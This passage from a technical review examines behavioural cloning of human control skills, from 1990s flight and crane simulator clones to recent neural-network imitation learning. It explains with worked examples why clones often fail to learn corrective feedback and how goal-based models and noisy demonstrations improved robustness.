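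The rule also corrects deviations in only one direction. If the nose sinks to 3 degrees, the rule pulls it up again. If a gust lifts it to 25 degrees, the rule centers the stick, which leaves the nose where it is. The clone learned from the pilot how to correct a low nose, but the pilot may never have needed to correct a high one in 30 calm take-offs.

Separate decision trees can produce coordinated control without any direct link between them. In simplified rules for the left turn, the roller tree banks the aircraft until the wings tilt by more than 8 degrees, and the elevator tree pulls the stick back once the tilt exceeds 2 degrees. Together they produce a coordinated turn. Because the elevator tree reacts to the tilt that the roller tree causes, the coordination depends on the aircraft responding as it did in the recordings.

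### What the pilots' data did not supply

The clone flew the whole route, but it learned only part of what that required.

| Part of the autopilot | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The seven stages and their order | The researchers |
| When to switch to the next stage | Code written by hand |
| The quantities available to the trees | The researchers |
| The steps for each control | Analysis of each pilot's most frequent settings |
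| The reaction delay | The researchers' estimate |
| Gradual movement of the controls | An averaging buffer that the researchers added |
| The amount of pruning | Trial flights in the simulator |
| The questions, thresholds and actions in each tree | Learned from the pilot |

Sammut defends the division into stages by arguing that the pilots knew the stages too. That is fair, but it means the clone never had to work out what to do next. The experiment tested whether a program could learn the reactions within each stage.

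The averaging buffer also made the clone's flying smoother by setting each control to the average of the last few commands. Without it, a tree could move the stick instantly from one position to another. Averaging adds a delay of about half the buffer's length, which reduces stability somewhat. If the simulator updated five times a second, for example, a buffer of five commands would add 0.4 seconds to the reaction delay.

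Pruning by trial flight tested the clone on the simulated aircraft, which strict behavior cloning does not allow. Success in flight is a more direct test than prediction error, which proved misleading in Park and Levine's selection. But the simulator was calm, so pruning could remove a branch that mattered only in a gust without affecting the trial flights. The procedure also stopped just short of failure, so by design the final tree had little margin for error.

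The size of the trees suggests how much the program had generalized. Bain and Sammut report that the take-off rules took 221 lines of code for 1,804 examples, while the landing rules took 8,542 lines for 8,428 examples, or about one line per example. They estimate that the code overstates the trees' complexity by a factor of up to two. Even so, the landing rules look more like a record of the example landings than general rules for how to land.

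### Smooth in calm air

The 1992 clones flew very smoothly. Sammut attributes this to pruning, which appears to have removed the effects of the many stray actions in a pilot's log. Some of these actions came from inconsistency, and others were corrections the pilot had to make after a lapse of attention.

A pilot's correction after a lapse of attention is also an example of how to recover. Pruning removes branches that have few examples or contribute little to accuracy, so it can remove rare useful corrections along with rare meaningless twitches. If 20 examples out of 8,000 show the pilot recovering from a steep bank, a tree that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. Pruning may therefore cause both the clean-up effect and the loss of the stabilizing strategy, although the 1992 study didn't measure how many recoveries pruning removed.

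Three pilots are also too few to show how reliably the method works. Even three perfect clones wouldn't have ruled out a method that works for only 37% of pilots, since such a method would succeed with all three 5% of the time. More test flights with the same clone would have added little, because a simulator with no random disturbances repeats nearly the same flight from the same starting point. Urbančič and Bratko concluded in their review that the method couldn't guarantee a high probability of getting a successful clone from a given set of data.

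### When conditions changed

Clones of crane operators had the same weakness. Urbančič and Bratko had twelve volunteers learn to operate a simulated container crane, moving a load that swung on a rope. Six saw a picture of the crane. The other six saw only instrument readings and did not know they were operating a crane, but they did just as well. Sammut takes this as a sign that the skill does not depend on a conscious model of the machine.

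The crane clones sometimes outperformed their trainers, but neither they nor the flight clones could handle much variation in the starting conditions or disturbances during the task. The crane trees predicted numerical settings instead of categories, and the researchers did not divide the task into stages, so the flight experiment's use of categories and stages can't fully explain why its clones were brittle.

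Sammut's explanation is that the data contained too few examples of how to get back to the desired state, because a pilot has nothing more to do once the aircraft is flying straight and level in still air. D. Arentz tested this idea in *The Effect of Disturbances in Behavioural Cloning*, a 1994 thesis at the University of New South Wales, by adding random disturbances such as turbulence to the simulator while people flew. The resulting clones could cope with variations in the aircraft's operating conditions.

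This is the most direct evidence from the period that whether a clone learns to correct deviations depends on the recordings as well as the learning program. Sammut's account gives no success rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The identification studies give a second reason to expect the effect, since an outside disturbance also reduces the bias in the estimated gain. Sammut warns that training with disturbances helps only to some extent, because the clone still has no representation of its goal.

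A clone of a factory scheduler fits the same pattern. Kerr and Kibira recorded a person assigning workers to the stations of a simulated telephone production line over 200 shifts. The scheduler reassigned workers at the start of a shift, at breaks, and whenever a machine broke down or a queue of unfinished telephones grew too long or too short, so many of the recorded decisions were responses to problems. In 25 simulated shifts with random variations, the clone did at least as well as the person. The comparison with flying is loose, because a scheduler acts only occasionally and has time to recover from a poor decision.

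The shortage of recoveries could also affect a more recent use of pilot clones. In *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots* (2024), Guevarra, Das and colleagues clone qualified instructors' flying and use the clone's decisions to detect students' errors in straight and level flight. Students are likely to stray into states that instructors seldom reach, which is when they most need help. Unless the instructors' recordings include recoveries, the clone's judgment will be least reliable in those states.

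### The F-16 report and the 1995 correction

Camacho used the same approach at the Turing Institute in Glasgow to build an autopilot for a simulated F-16 fighter. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) compares the autopilot to a committee, with separate "subpilots" for the rudder, elevators, rollers and thrust, and a flight plan as chairman. The flight plan contains only the order of the stages and the conditions for recognizing when each one begins. The autopilot contained 72 learned behaviors.

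Michie and Camacho reported a clean-up effect, in which the autopilots flew the F-16 under tighter control than the person they copied. Michie (1993) had gone further a year earlier, in a chapter of *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence*, and credited clones with "run-time dependability beyond the capacities of their human exemplars."

Tight control in calm conditions is weak evidence of dependability. In the one-number example, suppose the human has a gain of 0.5 and white noise with variance N, while the clone has gain k and no noise at all. An outside disturbance with variance D affects both. The variance of the deviation then settles at

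human: (N + D) / 0.75

clone: D / (1 − (1 − k)²)

The table gives the typical deviation, the square root of this variance, as a multiple of the typical size of the human's noise.

| Controller | No disturbance | D = 0.1N | D = N | D = 10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, gain 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 3.83 |
| Clone, gain 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.15 | 3.65 |
| Clone, gain 0.07 | 0 | 0.86 | 2.72 | 8.60 |

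The clone with gain 0.07 corrects deviations much more weakly than the human, yet it holds x closer to zero as long as the variance of the disturbance is less than about 22% of the variance of the human's noise. With no disturbance, it scores exactly as well as the clone that kept the human's gain. A clone can therefore do well in a still-air test by leaving out the pilot's noise, even if it has lost most of the pilot's ability to correct deviations.

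Camacho and Michie published a notice titled "Behavioral Cloning: A Correction" in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 16, No. 2) in 1995. That year, Michie wrote that learning from expert performance "requires more than mindless imitation," and reported Urbančič and Bratko's conclusion that clones typically coped poorly with changes in the task.

Camacho and Brazdil later wrote that the clones in both the 1992 experiment and the F-16 experiment lacked robustness, and they blamed the form of the rules. Each rule links a range of situations directly to a control setting, so the clone has to store a setting for every situation it might meet. The method also allowed little variation in the recordings, because the rules were tied to one flight plan. They conjectured that people control complex systems differently, and that a pilot who sees a deviation makes a rough correction, waits to see the effect, and then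 adjusts the correction. Camacho later built this procedure into new F-16 clones.

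## Simulator experiments that copied goals and corrections

The early clones mapped the state of the aircraft directly to a stick position. From the mid-1990s, several researchers instead had the learning program learn what the operator was aiming for and how the operator corrected the machine when it strayed. The new clones coped better with turbulence, changed starting points and unfamiliar routes. Some of that improvement came from the operators' recordings, and some from feedback that the researchers had designed into the clones.

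### Whether to act, and how much

Camacho's first revision gave the program the values that the pilot was trying to hold, so that it could combine recordings from different flight plans. The clones became more robust, though still not robust enough. The second revision, the incremental correction model, splits each decision into two steps:

change in control = 0, if the situation is acceptable

change in control = f(state, goals, other controls), otherwise

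One learned tree classifies the situation as acceptable or not, and another sets the size of the change. After each change, the clone waits for the effect to show before it acts again.

To test the model, Camacho and Brazdil used 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16, with the altitude, bank angle and final heading varied at random. The simulator recorded ten samples per second, about 481,000 in total, or roughly nine minutes per turn. Its display showed the instruments but no landscape, so the pilot could not rely on cues that were missing from the log. Half the turns supplied the training data. The only pilot was one of the paper's authors, who knew what kind of model the recordings were meant to fit, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether other pilots work this way.

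The pilot left the controls alone most of the time, so the researchers trained the first tree on equal numbers of changes and non-changes. They then threw out every change this tree failed to predict and trained the second tree on the rest. This removes stray movements, but it could also remove corrections the pilot made for reasons the first tree hadn't learned.

A version built with C4.5, the program behind the 1992 clones, flew all 90 turns without crashing, which was the only requirement for success. Another version used CART, which can predict quantities as well as categories. The table gives the average distance from each goal on the 45 turns not used for training.

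| Pilot | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| C4.5 clone | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| CART clone | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

Both clones held bank angle and climb rate more tightly than the human. The CART clone also did better than the human on altitude, but the C4.5 clone did worse. An aircraft at the wrong altitude has to climb or descend to get back, so the C4.5 clone's steady climb rate and poor altitude control suggest that it was slow to correct altitude errors. Camacho and Brazdil count the results as a clean-up effect. But they describe no flights in turbulence, so the clones may have done better only because they left out the pilot's noise.

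A third version used logical rules containing linear equations. It predicted the pilot's control changes on the held-out turns slightly better than the CART clone, but it could not complete the 90 missions. Camacho and Brazdil had added the equations so that the clone could extrapolate to larger deviations than the pilot had encountered, but the extrapolation produced very large control movements that made the aircraft unstable. The C4.5 clone flew every turn, although its typical error on the ailerons, which bank the wings, was two and a half times as large as the third version's.

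The C4.5 clone was also poor at predicting when the pilot would act. Its first tree was wrong 39% of the time for the ailerons and 42% for the elevators, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correction that comes a moment before or after the pilot's counts as an error but may work just as well, which is probably why the clone could fly.

The incremental form supplies some of the feedback. In the one-number example, a steady crosswind of 0.01 left the human permanently 0.02 off target. An incremental controller could instead change u at each step by −0.1x(t) − 0.5(x(t) − x(t−1)). With the same crosswind, x then peaks at about 0.015 and returns to zero, because the control keeps changing as long as x is off target. Without the second term, which responds to the rate of change, x would swing back and forth forever; Camacho and Brazdil's trees also received rates of change as inputs. The F-16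 clone may leave a small error because it stops adjusting once the situation is acceptable. But its tendency to remove lasting offsets comes from the form of the rule, so the clone would have it even if the pilot did not.

### A load on a swinging rope

Urbančič and Bratko's crane clones were regression trees that went directly from the state of the crane to the forces on the trolley and the rope, without goals or increments. The task was to move a load 60 meters sideways and let the rope out from 20 to 32 meters, finishing with almost no swing. According to Sammut, an experienced operator starts the trolley, slows it so that the load overtakes it, then speeds it up to catch the load just above the target.

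*Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) reports that the six volunteers who saw only instrument readings each made 200 attempts, which took eight to ten hours. All six eventually succeeded. After they compared notes, one cut his best time from 76 seconds to 57 in 50 more attempts. His strategy stayed broadly the same, and he attributed the improvement to a single number he had not known.

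Swing was also the main problem for the direct clones. Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, write that typically well under half of the clones built as trees worked at all, and that slow, cautious recordings were by far the most useful for training them. The fastest operators made the load swing hard and then damped the swing with precise timing that the trees could not reproduce.

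In *Skill Reconstruction as Induction of LQ Controllers with Subgoals* (1997), Suc and Bratko replaced the trees with linear-quadratic regulators, which weigh deviations against effort, as the optimal control model of the pilot does. Their program learned an approximate model of the crane from the recordings and used it to infer which subgoals the operator was pursuing at each stage. According to Camacho and Brazdil, these clones had no difficulty with the swing and did better than the regression trees.

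Much of that stability comes from the regulator. For the one-number plant, a regulator that minimizes x² + ru² has a gain of 0.5 if r is 2, and about 0.1 if r is 100. The gain stays between 0 and 1 whatever r is, and every gain in that range except 0 shrinks deviations. If the program's estimate of how much the operator cares about effort is wrong, the clone will correct too slowly or too quickly, but it cannot amplify deviations as long as its model of the plant is right.

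### Learning the path and the plant separately

Suc and Bratko then made the split more general. In place of a single rule for actions, an indirect clone has two learned parts, a rule for the desired next state and a model of how the plant responds to actions:

action = the A that brings model(state, A) closest to the desired next state

In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko (2000) characterize the learner's error and say the result plausibly explains why indirect clones usually do better. The one-number example shows how splitting the problem can help.

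Suppose the operator wants x to be zero, and the clone has learned that goal correctly. In the true plant, a control input u changes x by u, but the clone's model predicts a change of m·u, where m should be 1. The clone therefore applies u = −x/m, which multiplies the deviation by 1 − 1/m at each step.

| m in the clone's model | Factor per step | x after 5 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.5 | −7.6 |
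| 0.7 | −0.43 | −0.01 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 2 | 32 |

The loop still shrinks deviations when the model is badly wrong, provided that m has the right sign and is more than half its true value. An error in the goal also has a limited effect. If the clone's estimate of the goal is 0.01, x settles at 0.01 for any such m. In the first section, an error of 0.01 in every action left the weak clone 0.14 off.

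Operators' noise also harms a model of the plant less than it harms a model of the operator. Drift in a pilot's hand biases the gain fitted to the pilot, but it provides useful data about the aircraft, which responds to the drift as it would to any other action. The aircraft's path is often smoother than the pilot's actions, so averaging distorts the path less, even when the pilot controls in pulses.

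Splitting the problem does not remove every bias. In the earlier calm-air example, a program that predicts the next state from the current one learns that x should become 0.93x. With a perfect model of the plant, the indirect clone then has a gain of 0.07, the same as the direct clone. The split protects the stabilizing strategy when the program learns a destination, but the bias returns if it learns how fast the operator approached that destination.

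### What the crane operators contributed

For the 1999 study, Suc and Bratko chose recordings from the fastest operator, the kind that had defeated the regression trees. Their program searched for equations that held along the recorded path and found this one for the trolley's desired velocity:

velocity = 0.902 + 0.090X − 0.0018X² + 0.050φ

X is the trolley's position and φ is the rope's angle. With no swing, the trolley should start at about 0.9 meters per second, reach 2 meters per second at around 25 meters and come almost to rest at 60 meters. A second equation gave the rope's length, but the result was 1.3 meters too short at the target, so the researchers added 1.3 by hand.

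The last term, 0.050φ, captures how the operator damped the swing. If φ is in degrees, the trolley moves 0.05 meters per second faster for each degree that the load is ahead of it. For a simple pendulum on a 25-meter rope, with a trolley that follows the rule exactly, each ten-second swing would be 56% as large as the last. With the sign reversed, each swing would be 78% larger than the last. In this case, the clone did learn a stabilizing strategy from a person, using a recording full of large deviations and corrections.

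Suc and Bratko next examined how much the exact numbers mattered. They kept only the directions of the relationships, in which desired velocity rises with the swing angle, rises with position early in the move, and falls with position later. They replaced the learned equation with randomly generated curves that followed these directions, and varied the point where the trolley should start slowing down. They also required the trolley to start toward the target and stop there. In a second experiment, they restricted the curves to simple formulas and added more knowledge of the task, such as a smooth transition between the two phases.

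| Controllers | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Random curves | 90 | 75 |
| Random curves, changed starting positions and rope angles | 180 | 162 |
| Simple formulas with task knowledge | 120 | 100 |
| The same, and required to travel fast when far from the target | 180 | 180 |

The last group averaged 48 seconds, compared with 84 for the third group. The quickest in the last group took 38 seconds, while the fastest human recording took 51. Most of the clones' speed therefore came from constraints the researchers wrote. Success depended little on the operator's exact curves, since random curves worked five times out of six.

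These clones also fall outside the strict definition of behavior cloning, because each one stored every new state it met while running the crane and used those states to refine its model of the plant.

A later program, QUIN, learned the directions directly from the data. Bratko and Šuc (2003), in *Qualitative Data Mining and Its Applications*, used it to compare two operators. Operator L accelerated hard, and L's rule responds to the swing from the beginning. Operator S moved gently enough to avoid large swings, and S's rule uses the rope angle only after the trolley has reached the target. L finished 20 to 30% sooner. If a gust set the load swinging halfway across, a clone that followed S's rule would not correct the swing, although S might well have. Cautious recordings suited the direct clones because they contained little difficult swing control, but this also means they contain few examples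 of recovery.

### Flying in turbulence

Bain and Sammut made a similar split for flight control with a system called GRAIL. It learned one set of rules for what the pilot was aiming for, such as a certain nose angle at a certain height, and another for what each control does to the aircraft. The take-off rules needed 65 lines of code and one recorded flight, compared with 221 lines and 30 flights for the 1992 method. GRAIL's rules for the approach to landing were also far shorter, but it had not yet landed the aircraft, and Bain and Sammut had not yet tested its robustness to new starting conditions.

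In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) describe a system that learned both the goal settings and the control skill from pilots, and flew maneuvers in turbulence. They also reused the learned maneuvers on a flight path that included new maneuvers. Performance improved when they compensated for the pilots' reaction times and habit of anticipating the next goal.

*Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, by Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, reports the most detailed results. Three pilots flew a simulated training aircraft around a circuit marked by eight square windows in the sky, each 200 feet across, and then landed. The researchers gave QUIN the angles from the aircraft to the next window. From some of the recordings, it learned a simple rule: bank toward the window, more steeply the further it is to one side, and raise or lower the nose toward it in the same way. The rule learned from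 a more experienced pilot, who also used the flaps, took them into account.

The other half of the clone is a simple linear model of the aircraft, fitted to three flights. Its roll equation is close to the one-number plant. The roll angle one second later is 0.994 times the current angle plus 2.8 times the stick position, plus some small terms. To reach a desired roll angle, the clone divides the remaining error by about 2.8 and moves the stick by that amount. This is ordinary proportional feedback, and it comes from inverting the model rather than from copying the pilot's stick movements.

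As with the crane, the researchers generated random curves that obeyed the learned rule. They added a few constraints, such as keeping the wings level when the window is straight ahead. Of 50 such clones, 27 completed the circuit fully or partially. A partial success meant flying through at least five windows, missing the others by less than 100 feet, and landing safely.

Šuc and colleagues then tested ten clones that had fully completed the circuit in conditions absent from the recordings. In turbulence, all ten completed it at least partially. Eight managed a changed route that included a climbing right turn, which the pilots had never flown, and a sharper left turn than any in the recordings. Results were similar when the new route and turbulence were combined. These are much stronger tests than the calm flights of the early 1990s, but the researchers had already selected these clones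 by flying them in the simulator. Someone with only the recordings could not have distinguished the 23 clones that failed from the other 27.

The clones' rule for airspeed still depended on the original route. It used the aircraft's position relative to the runway, so it might not suit a different flight plan. Šuc and colleagues also had to choose by hand which quantities the clones should treat as targets.

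Recordings can also contain several conflicting actions for the same situation, a problem Morales and Sammut addressed in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*. Their program learned a set of candidate actions from people's flights and from an exploration phase, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose among them. The resulting controller flew through different points in space and in different levels of turbulence. Because the program practiced in the simulator, the recordings alone don't explain its robustness.

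### Copied skill or built-in feedback

In the crane and circuit experiments, the direction of each response came from the operators' recordings, but its strength mostly came from the researchers or a random number generator. Šuc and colleagues found that one simple clone flew well whether it banked by 1.8 or 3 degrees for each degree the window was to the side. Tripling the response of the nose also did no harm. The clones were stable, but these results give little evidence that they reduced deviations at the same rate as the pilots, as they would if they had inherited the pilots' strategy.

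The directions matter, as the reversed swing rule shows. But an engineer could work out the swing rule from the physics of a pendulum, and turning toward the destination is obvious. Neither the 1999 crane study nor the circuit study compared its clones with controllers that had the same structure but directions chosen by an engineer, so neither shows how much the recordings added.

One project comes close to that comparison. In 1995, David Stirling built controllers for the simulated flight of the 1992 study without copying any pilot's actions. An expert gave a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly each control affects each quantity, such as roll or airspeed. A program used these numbers to work out which control to use for each deviation and what to do if a control failed. An ordinary proportional controller then set the size of each correction. The expert also had to state the goals precisely.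 For the left turn, these included a roll of 25 ± 2 degrees and an airspeed of 100 ± 40 knots. Bain and Sammut report that this method had so far produced smoother and more robust controllers than cloning, but required much more help from the expert.

This supports the view that explicit goals and built-in feedback account for most of the improvement in robustness. The recordings still matter, since Arentz had made direct clones more robust without goals, just by adding disturbances while people flew.

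A clone can also succeed without resembling the person it learned from. Bratko had eight students practice balancing a simulated pole on a cart, guided only by a bar chart of four unnamed quantities. Two of the students who had managed it then spent about a week trying to write their skill as a program, but every version failed. One of them, Andrej Zalar, later made two careful recordings of himself and gave them to a program that fits a tree with a linear equation at the end of each branch. It produced several working clones.

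Bratko compared one of these clones with Zalar and with a standard textbook controller, which pushes left or right according to a weighted sum of the four quantities. The clone's equations had the same form as the standard controller's, and the clone moved the cart and pole more like that controller than like Zalar. It reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as Zalar did.

To get closer to what Zalar was doing, Bratko reduced the recordings to signs, such as whether the pole leaned left or right and which way it was rotating, and added the direction of the previous push. In the resulting tree, the person keeps pushing left while the pole rotates left and as it comes back up, until it is about upright, and does the reverse on the other side. The tree did not show exactly when to change direction, so Bratko went back to the numerical data and found a useful guide in the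 angle at the switch compared with how far the pole had last leaned. A clone that receives only the current state can't make that comparison, because the current state doesn't include the last lean.

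## Controlled tests of neural networks trained on human demonstrations

Neural networks can handle many more inputs than the early decision trees, so a clone can be given its recent history as well as the current state, which might help it capture timing like Zalar's. In experiments since 2019, the extra inputs sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes produced a clone that predicted the expert better but controlled the plant worse. Other experiments vary the demonstrations or the number of actions the network commits to at once. Many of these experiments use a trained program as the expert instead of a person, which makes comparisons cleaner but leaves out human delay and noise.

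### More information, worse control

Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn to drive from camera images, but only one can see the dashboard. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the network that can see the dashboard fails because it learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this example to explain causal confusion, in which a clone responds to something that merely accompanies the expert's action as if it were the cause.

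They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with synthetic demonstrations. One group of clones received the previous action as an extra input, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The other group saw the original game images or, in the control tasks, received random noise instead. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. With enough demonstrations, clones without the previous action approached the expert's score. Clones that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clones that received it predicted held-out actions better but scored lower.

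de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Clones learned from overhead images, either with or without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many such failures to one shortcut, repeating the previous action. Suppose a recording of 100 steps shows a driver waiting at a red light for 60 steps and then driving for 40. A clone that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong once, when the light changes. A clone that watches the light but misreads it 5% of the time is wrong about five times. The first clone has the lower prediction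 error, but if it controlled the car, it would keep repeating its own waiting and never leave the light.

In the recordings, the previous action helps predict the driver's next action because the driver chose it by looking at the light. Once the clone is driving, the previous action is the clone's own and doesn't reflect the driver's judgment of the light. Training can't reveal this difference because the previous action in every training example came from the driver. The two-state clone of pilot A failed in a similar way, by using past states to predict the pilot's noise.

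The network can often infer the previous action from two successive observations, even when it isn't given that action directly. Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, using trained programs as the experts. They hid the robots' velocities, so a clone that saw only the current joint positions lacked information it needed. Adding the previous positions supplied the velocities but also made the shortcut possible. The table gives the average reward, where higher is better.

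| Robot | Current positions only | With previous positions | With previous positions and the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

History helped in five of the six tasks, but most of these clones still did far worse than the expert. On every robot, a clone's next action was also easier to predict from its previous nine actions than the expert's was, and clones that were more repetitive than their experts tended to earn less reward. One Walker2d clone fell because it kept its right knee extended instead of bending it, and some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

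The remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the clone's internal representation, while the clone learns to prevent this. The second network also receives the current action, so the clone loses only information about the previous action that the current one doesn't contain. On Hopper, this step alone increased the clone's prediction error more than tenfold, yet raised its reward from 293 to 683. The full method, which produced the rewards in the table, also limits how much information the representation can carry.

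### When a clone's own actions mislead it

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that clones rely too much on their own past actions but dispute the causal explanation. A confounder is usually a hidden common cause, whereas the previous action in these experiments is visible. They argue that ordinary cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every combination of inputs. They blame limited data, or a network that can't represent the expert's rule. The clone then makes errors in situations that are rare in the demonstrations, and its own actions make those situations common.

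They distinguish three cases. If the network can represent the expert's rule and has enough data, ordinary cloning works. If the network can't represent the rule and the clone reaches states the expert never visited, the clone needs help from the expert, as in DAgger. Between these extremes, the network is still imperfect, but the expert visits every state the clone will reach at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the clone and the expert visit any state. The extra cost of ordinary cloning is then at most

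C · u · ε · T

where ε is the error rate on the demonstrations and u, as in DAgger's bound, is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over. With ε = 0.01, T = 100, u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 5, compared with 100 for the general bound εT². Recovery data lower C, because they make the states that follow a mistake less rare in the recordings. Spencer and colleagues also prove that a simulator can remove the factor C without further help from the expert, by showing which states the clone visits so that the training program can give those examples more weight.

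They could not demonstrate this advantage on the standard benchmarks because ordinary cloning already did too well. With 25 demonstration runs by a trained program, cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 5,349 on Walker2d against 5,496. Wen and colleagues' Hopper clones did much worse relative to their expert, probably largely because they weren't given velocities. The studies used different experts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Spencer and colleagues' view that hiding part of the state makes an easy task hard.

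The problem persists, whatever its cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a standing hazard and lists recent cases, including general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. None of the specialized remedies has been shown to work on a different form of the problem. The paper also describes a network whose input already contains part of the answer it must predict. Copying that part is the exact solution to the training problem, so more data can't remove the shortcut. One newer remedy, *GABRIL* (2025), uses recordings of people's gaze to steer the network's attention toward what mattered to them.

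### Skilled, unskilled and artificial demonstrators

The largest early comparison of human demonstrations is robomimic, reported in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). People operated simulated robot arms remotely. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, and six operators of varying skill recorded another 300. According to the Stanford AI Lab, operators had to work in pairs for Transport, a two-arm task. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of a clone that sees only the current state and one that uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

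| Task | One skilled operator, no memory | One skilled operator, memory | Six operators, no memory | Six operators, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can to a bin | 95 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Fit a square nut on a rod | 79 | 84 | 53 | 78 |
| Transport a hammer with two arms | 17 | 71 | 11 | 65 |

The six operators' data gave equal or worse results despite containing 100 more demonstrations. Memory helped most on the long hammer task and with mixed operators. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people don't act only on what they currently see, so the history in human demonstrations can contain real causes of an action as well as a shortcut.

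Adding the speed of the robot's hand or the state of its joints to the inputs cut success by 49 to 88% in relative terms for clones given exact object positions, but by only 2 to 29% for camera-based clones. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect the clones overfit to information the tasks didn't require. The clones could also infer much of the last action from the hand's speed, so copying that action may be part of the explanation, but the researchers didn't test this.

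Operator skill also mattered. On the nut task, the clone without memory succeeded 59% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, and 22% when trained on 100 from the two worst. Adding the worst operators' demonstrations to the best operators' lowered its success rate from 59% to 47%, but raised that of the clone with memory from 66% to 73%. One possible reason is that a network with memory can use recent actions to identify which operator's style it is following, so it doesn't have to average the styles. Urbančič and Bratko found in the 1990s that the best clones always came from one person's examples. The robomimic results suggest that this depends partly on the learner, although the best result on this task, 84%, still came from the single skilled operator's 200 demonstrations.

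The clone without memory lifted a cube 65% of the time after learning from machine demonstrations, compared with 100% after learning from human ones. But the machine data came from a program at successive stages of its own training and included many poor attempts, so the result doesn't show that people demonstrate better than competent programs. Success on machine data also may not carry over to human data. BCQ, a reinforcement learning method that works from recordings, reached 91% after training on the machine-generated cube data but only 14% after training on the six operators' nut demonstrations, where ordinary cloning reached 53%.

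These success rates are somewhat inflated. For clones given exact object positions, Mandlekar and colleagues tested each network 40 times during training, with 50 trials per test, and reported the best result. If a network's true success rate were 70% throughout and the tests were independent, the best of the 40 results would typically be about 83%. Someone without a simulator couldn't choose the best version this way. Choosing the version with the lowest prediction error on held-out demonstrations, or taking the final version, gave success rates 10 to 100% lower in relative terms.

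On a real robot arm, clones with memory lifted the cube in 97% of trials and moved the can in 73%. They completed the hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, in only 3% of trials (one of 30), compared with 67% in simulation. The tests varied where objects started but didn't push the arm off course, so they measured how often the clones finished a task, not how quickly they corrected deviations.

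### Noise while the expert demonstrates

Arentz had made flight clones more robust by adding turbulence while people flew. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, did something similar for neural networks but matched the disturbance to the clone's likely mistakes. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The expert gives some ordinary demonstrations, and a program trains a first clone.
2. The program measures how the clone's actions differ from the expert's, including which controls tend to go wrong together.
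3. The expert demonstrates again while the program adds random errors of that kind to the controls. The log keeps the action the expert intended.
4. The program trains a new clone on all the demonstrations.

DART matched DAgger in four simulated walking and running tasks where the expert was a trained program. On Humanoid, it needed a third of the computing time. While collecting data, it lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the partly trained clones that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert.

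Laskey and colleagues then asked four people to teach a real robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more under each of three conditions. The clones succeeded 49% of the time without added noise, 79% with moderate noise and 72% with twice as much. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher level may have been too much for the people. But with 20 trials for each person's clone, the gap between the two noise levels is only about one standard error. The gain from adding noise is much larger.

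Zhang and colleagues later proved when this kind of data is enough. The plant may be unstable by itself, but the expert must keep it stable, and the plant, the expert's rule and the clone's rule must all be smooth. Half the demonstrations contain noise of size σ and half don't. If σ is below a limit set by the smoothness, then

squared deviation in operation ≤ constant × T/σ² × squared prediction error

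with both errors summed over the run. The bound grows in proportion to the horizon T instead of exponentially. Larger noise, up to the limit, gives a better guarantee.

The noise doesn't have to move the state in every direction, because it enters the plant through the controls, as a clone's mistakes do, and so tends to push the state in the same directions. It most thoroughly covers the directions in which small mistakes grow fastest. In the earlier pair of plants with identical demonstrations, noise on the first control would have moved p away from zero and revealed the response the clone was missing.

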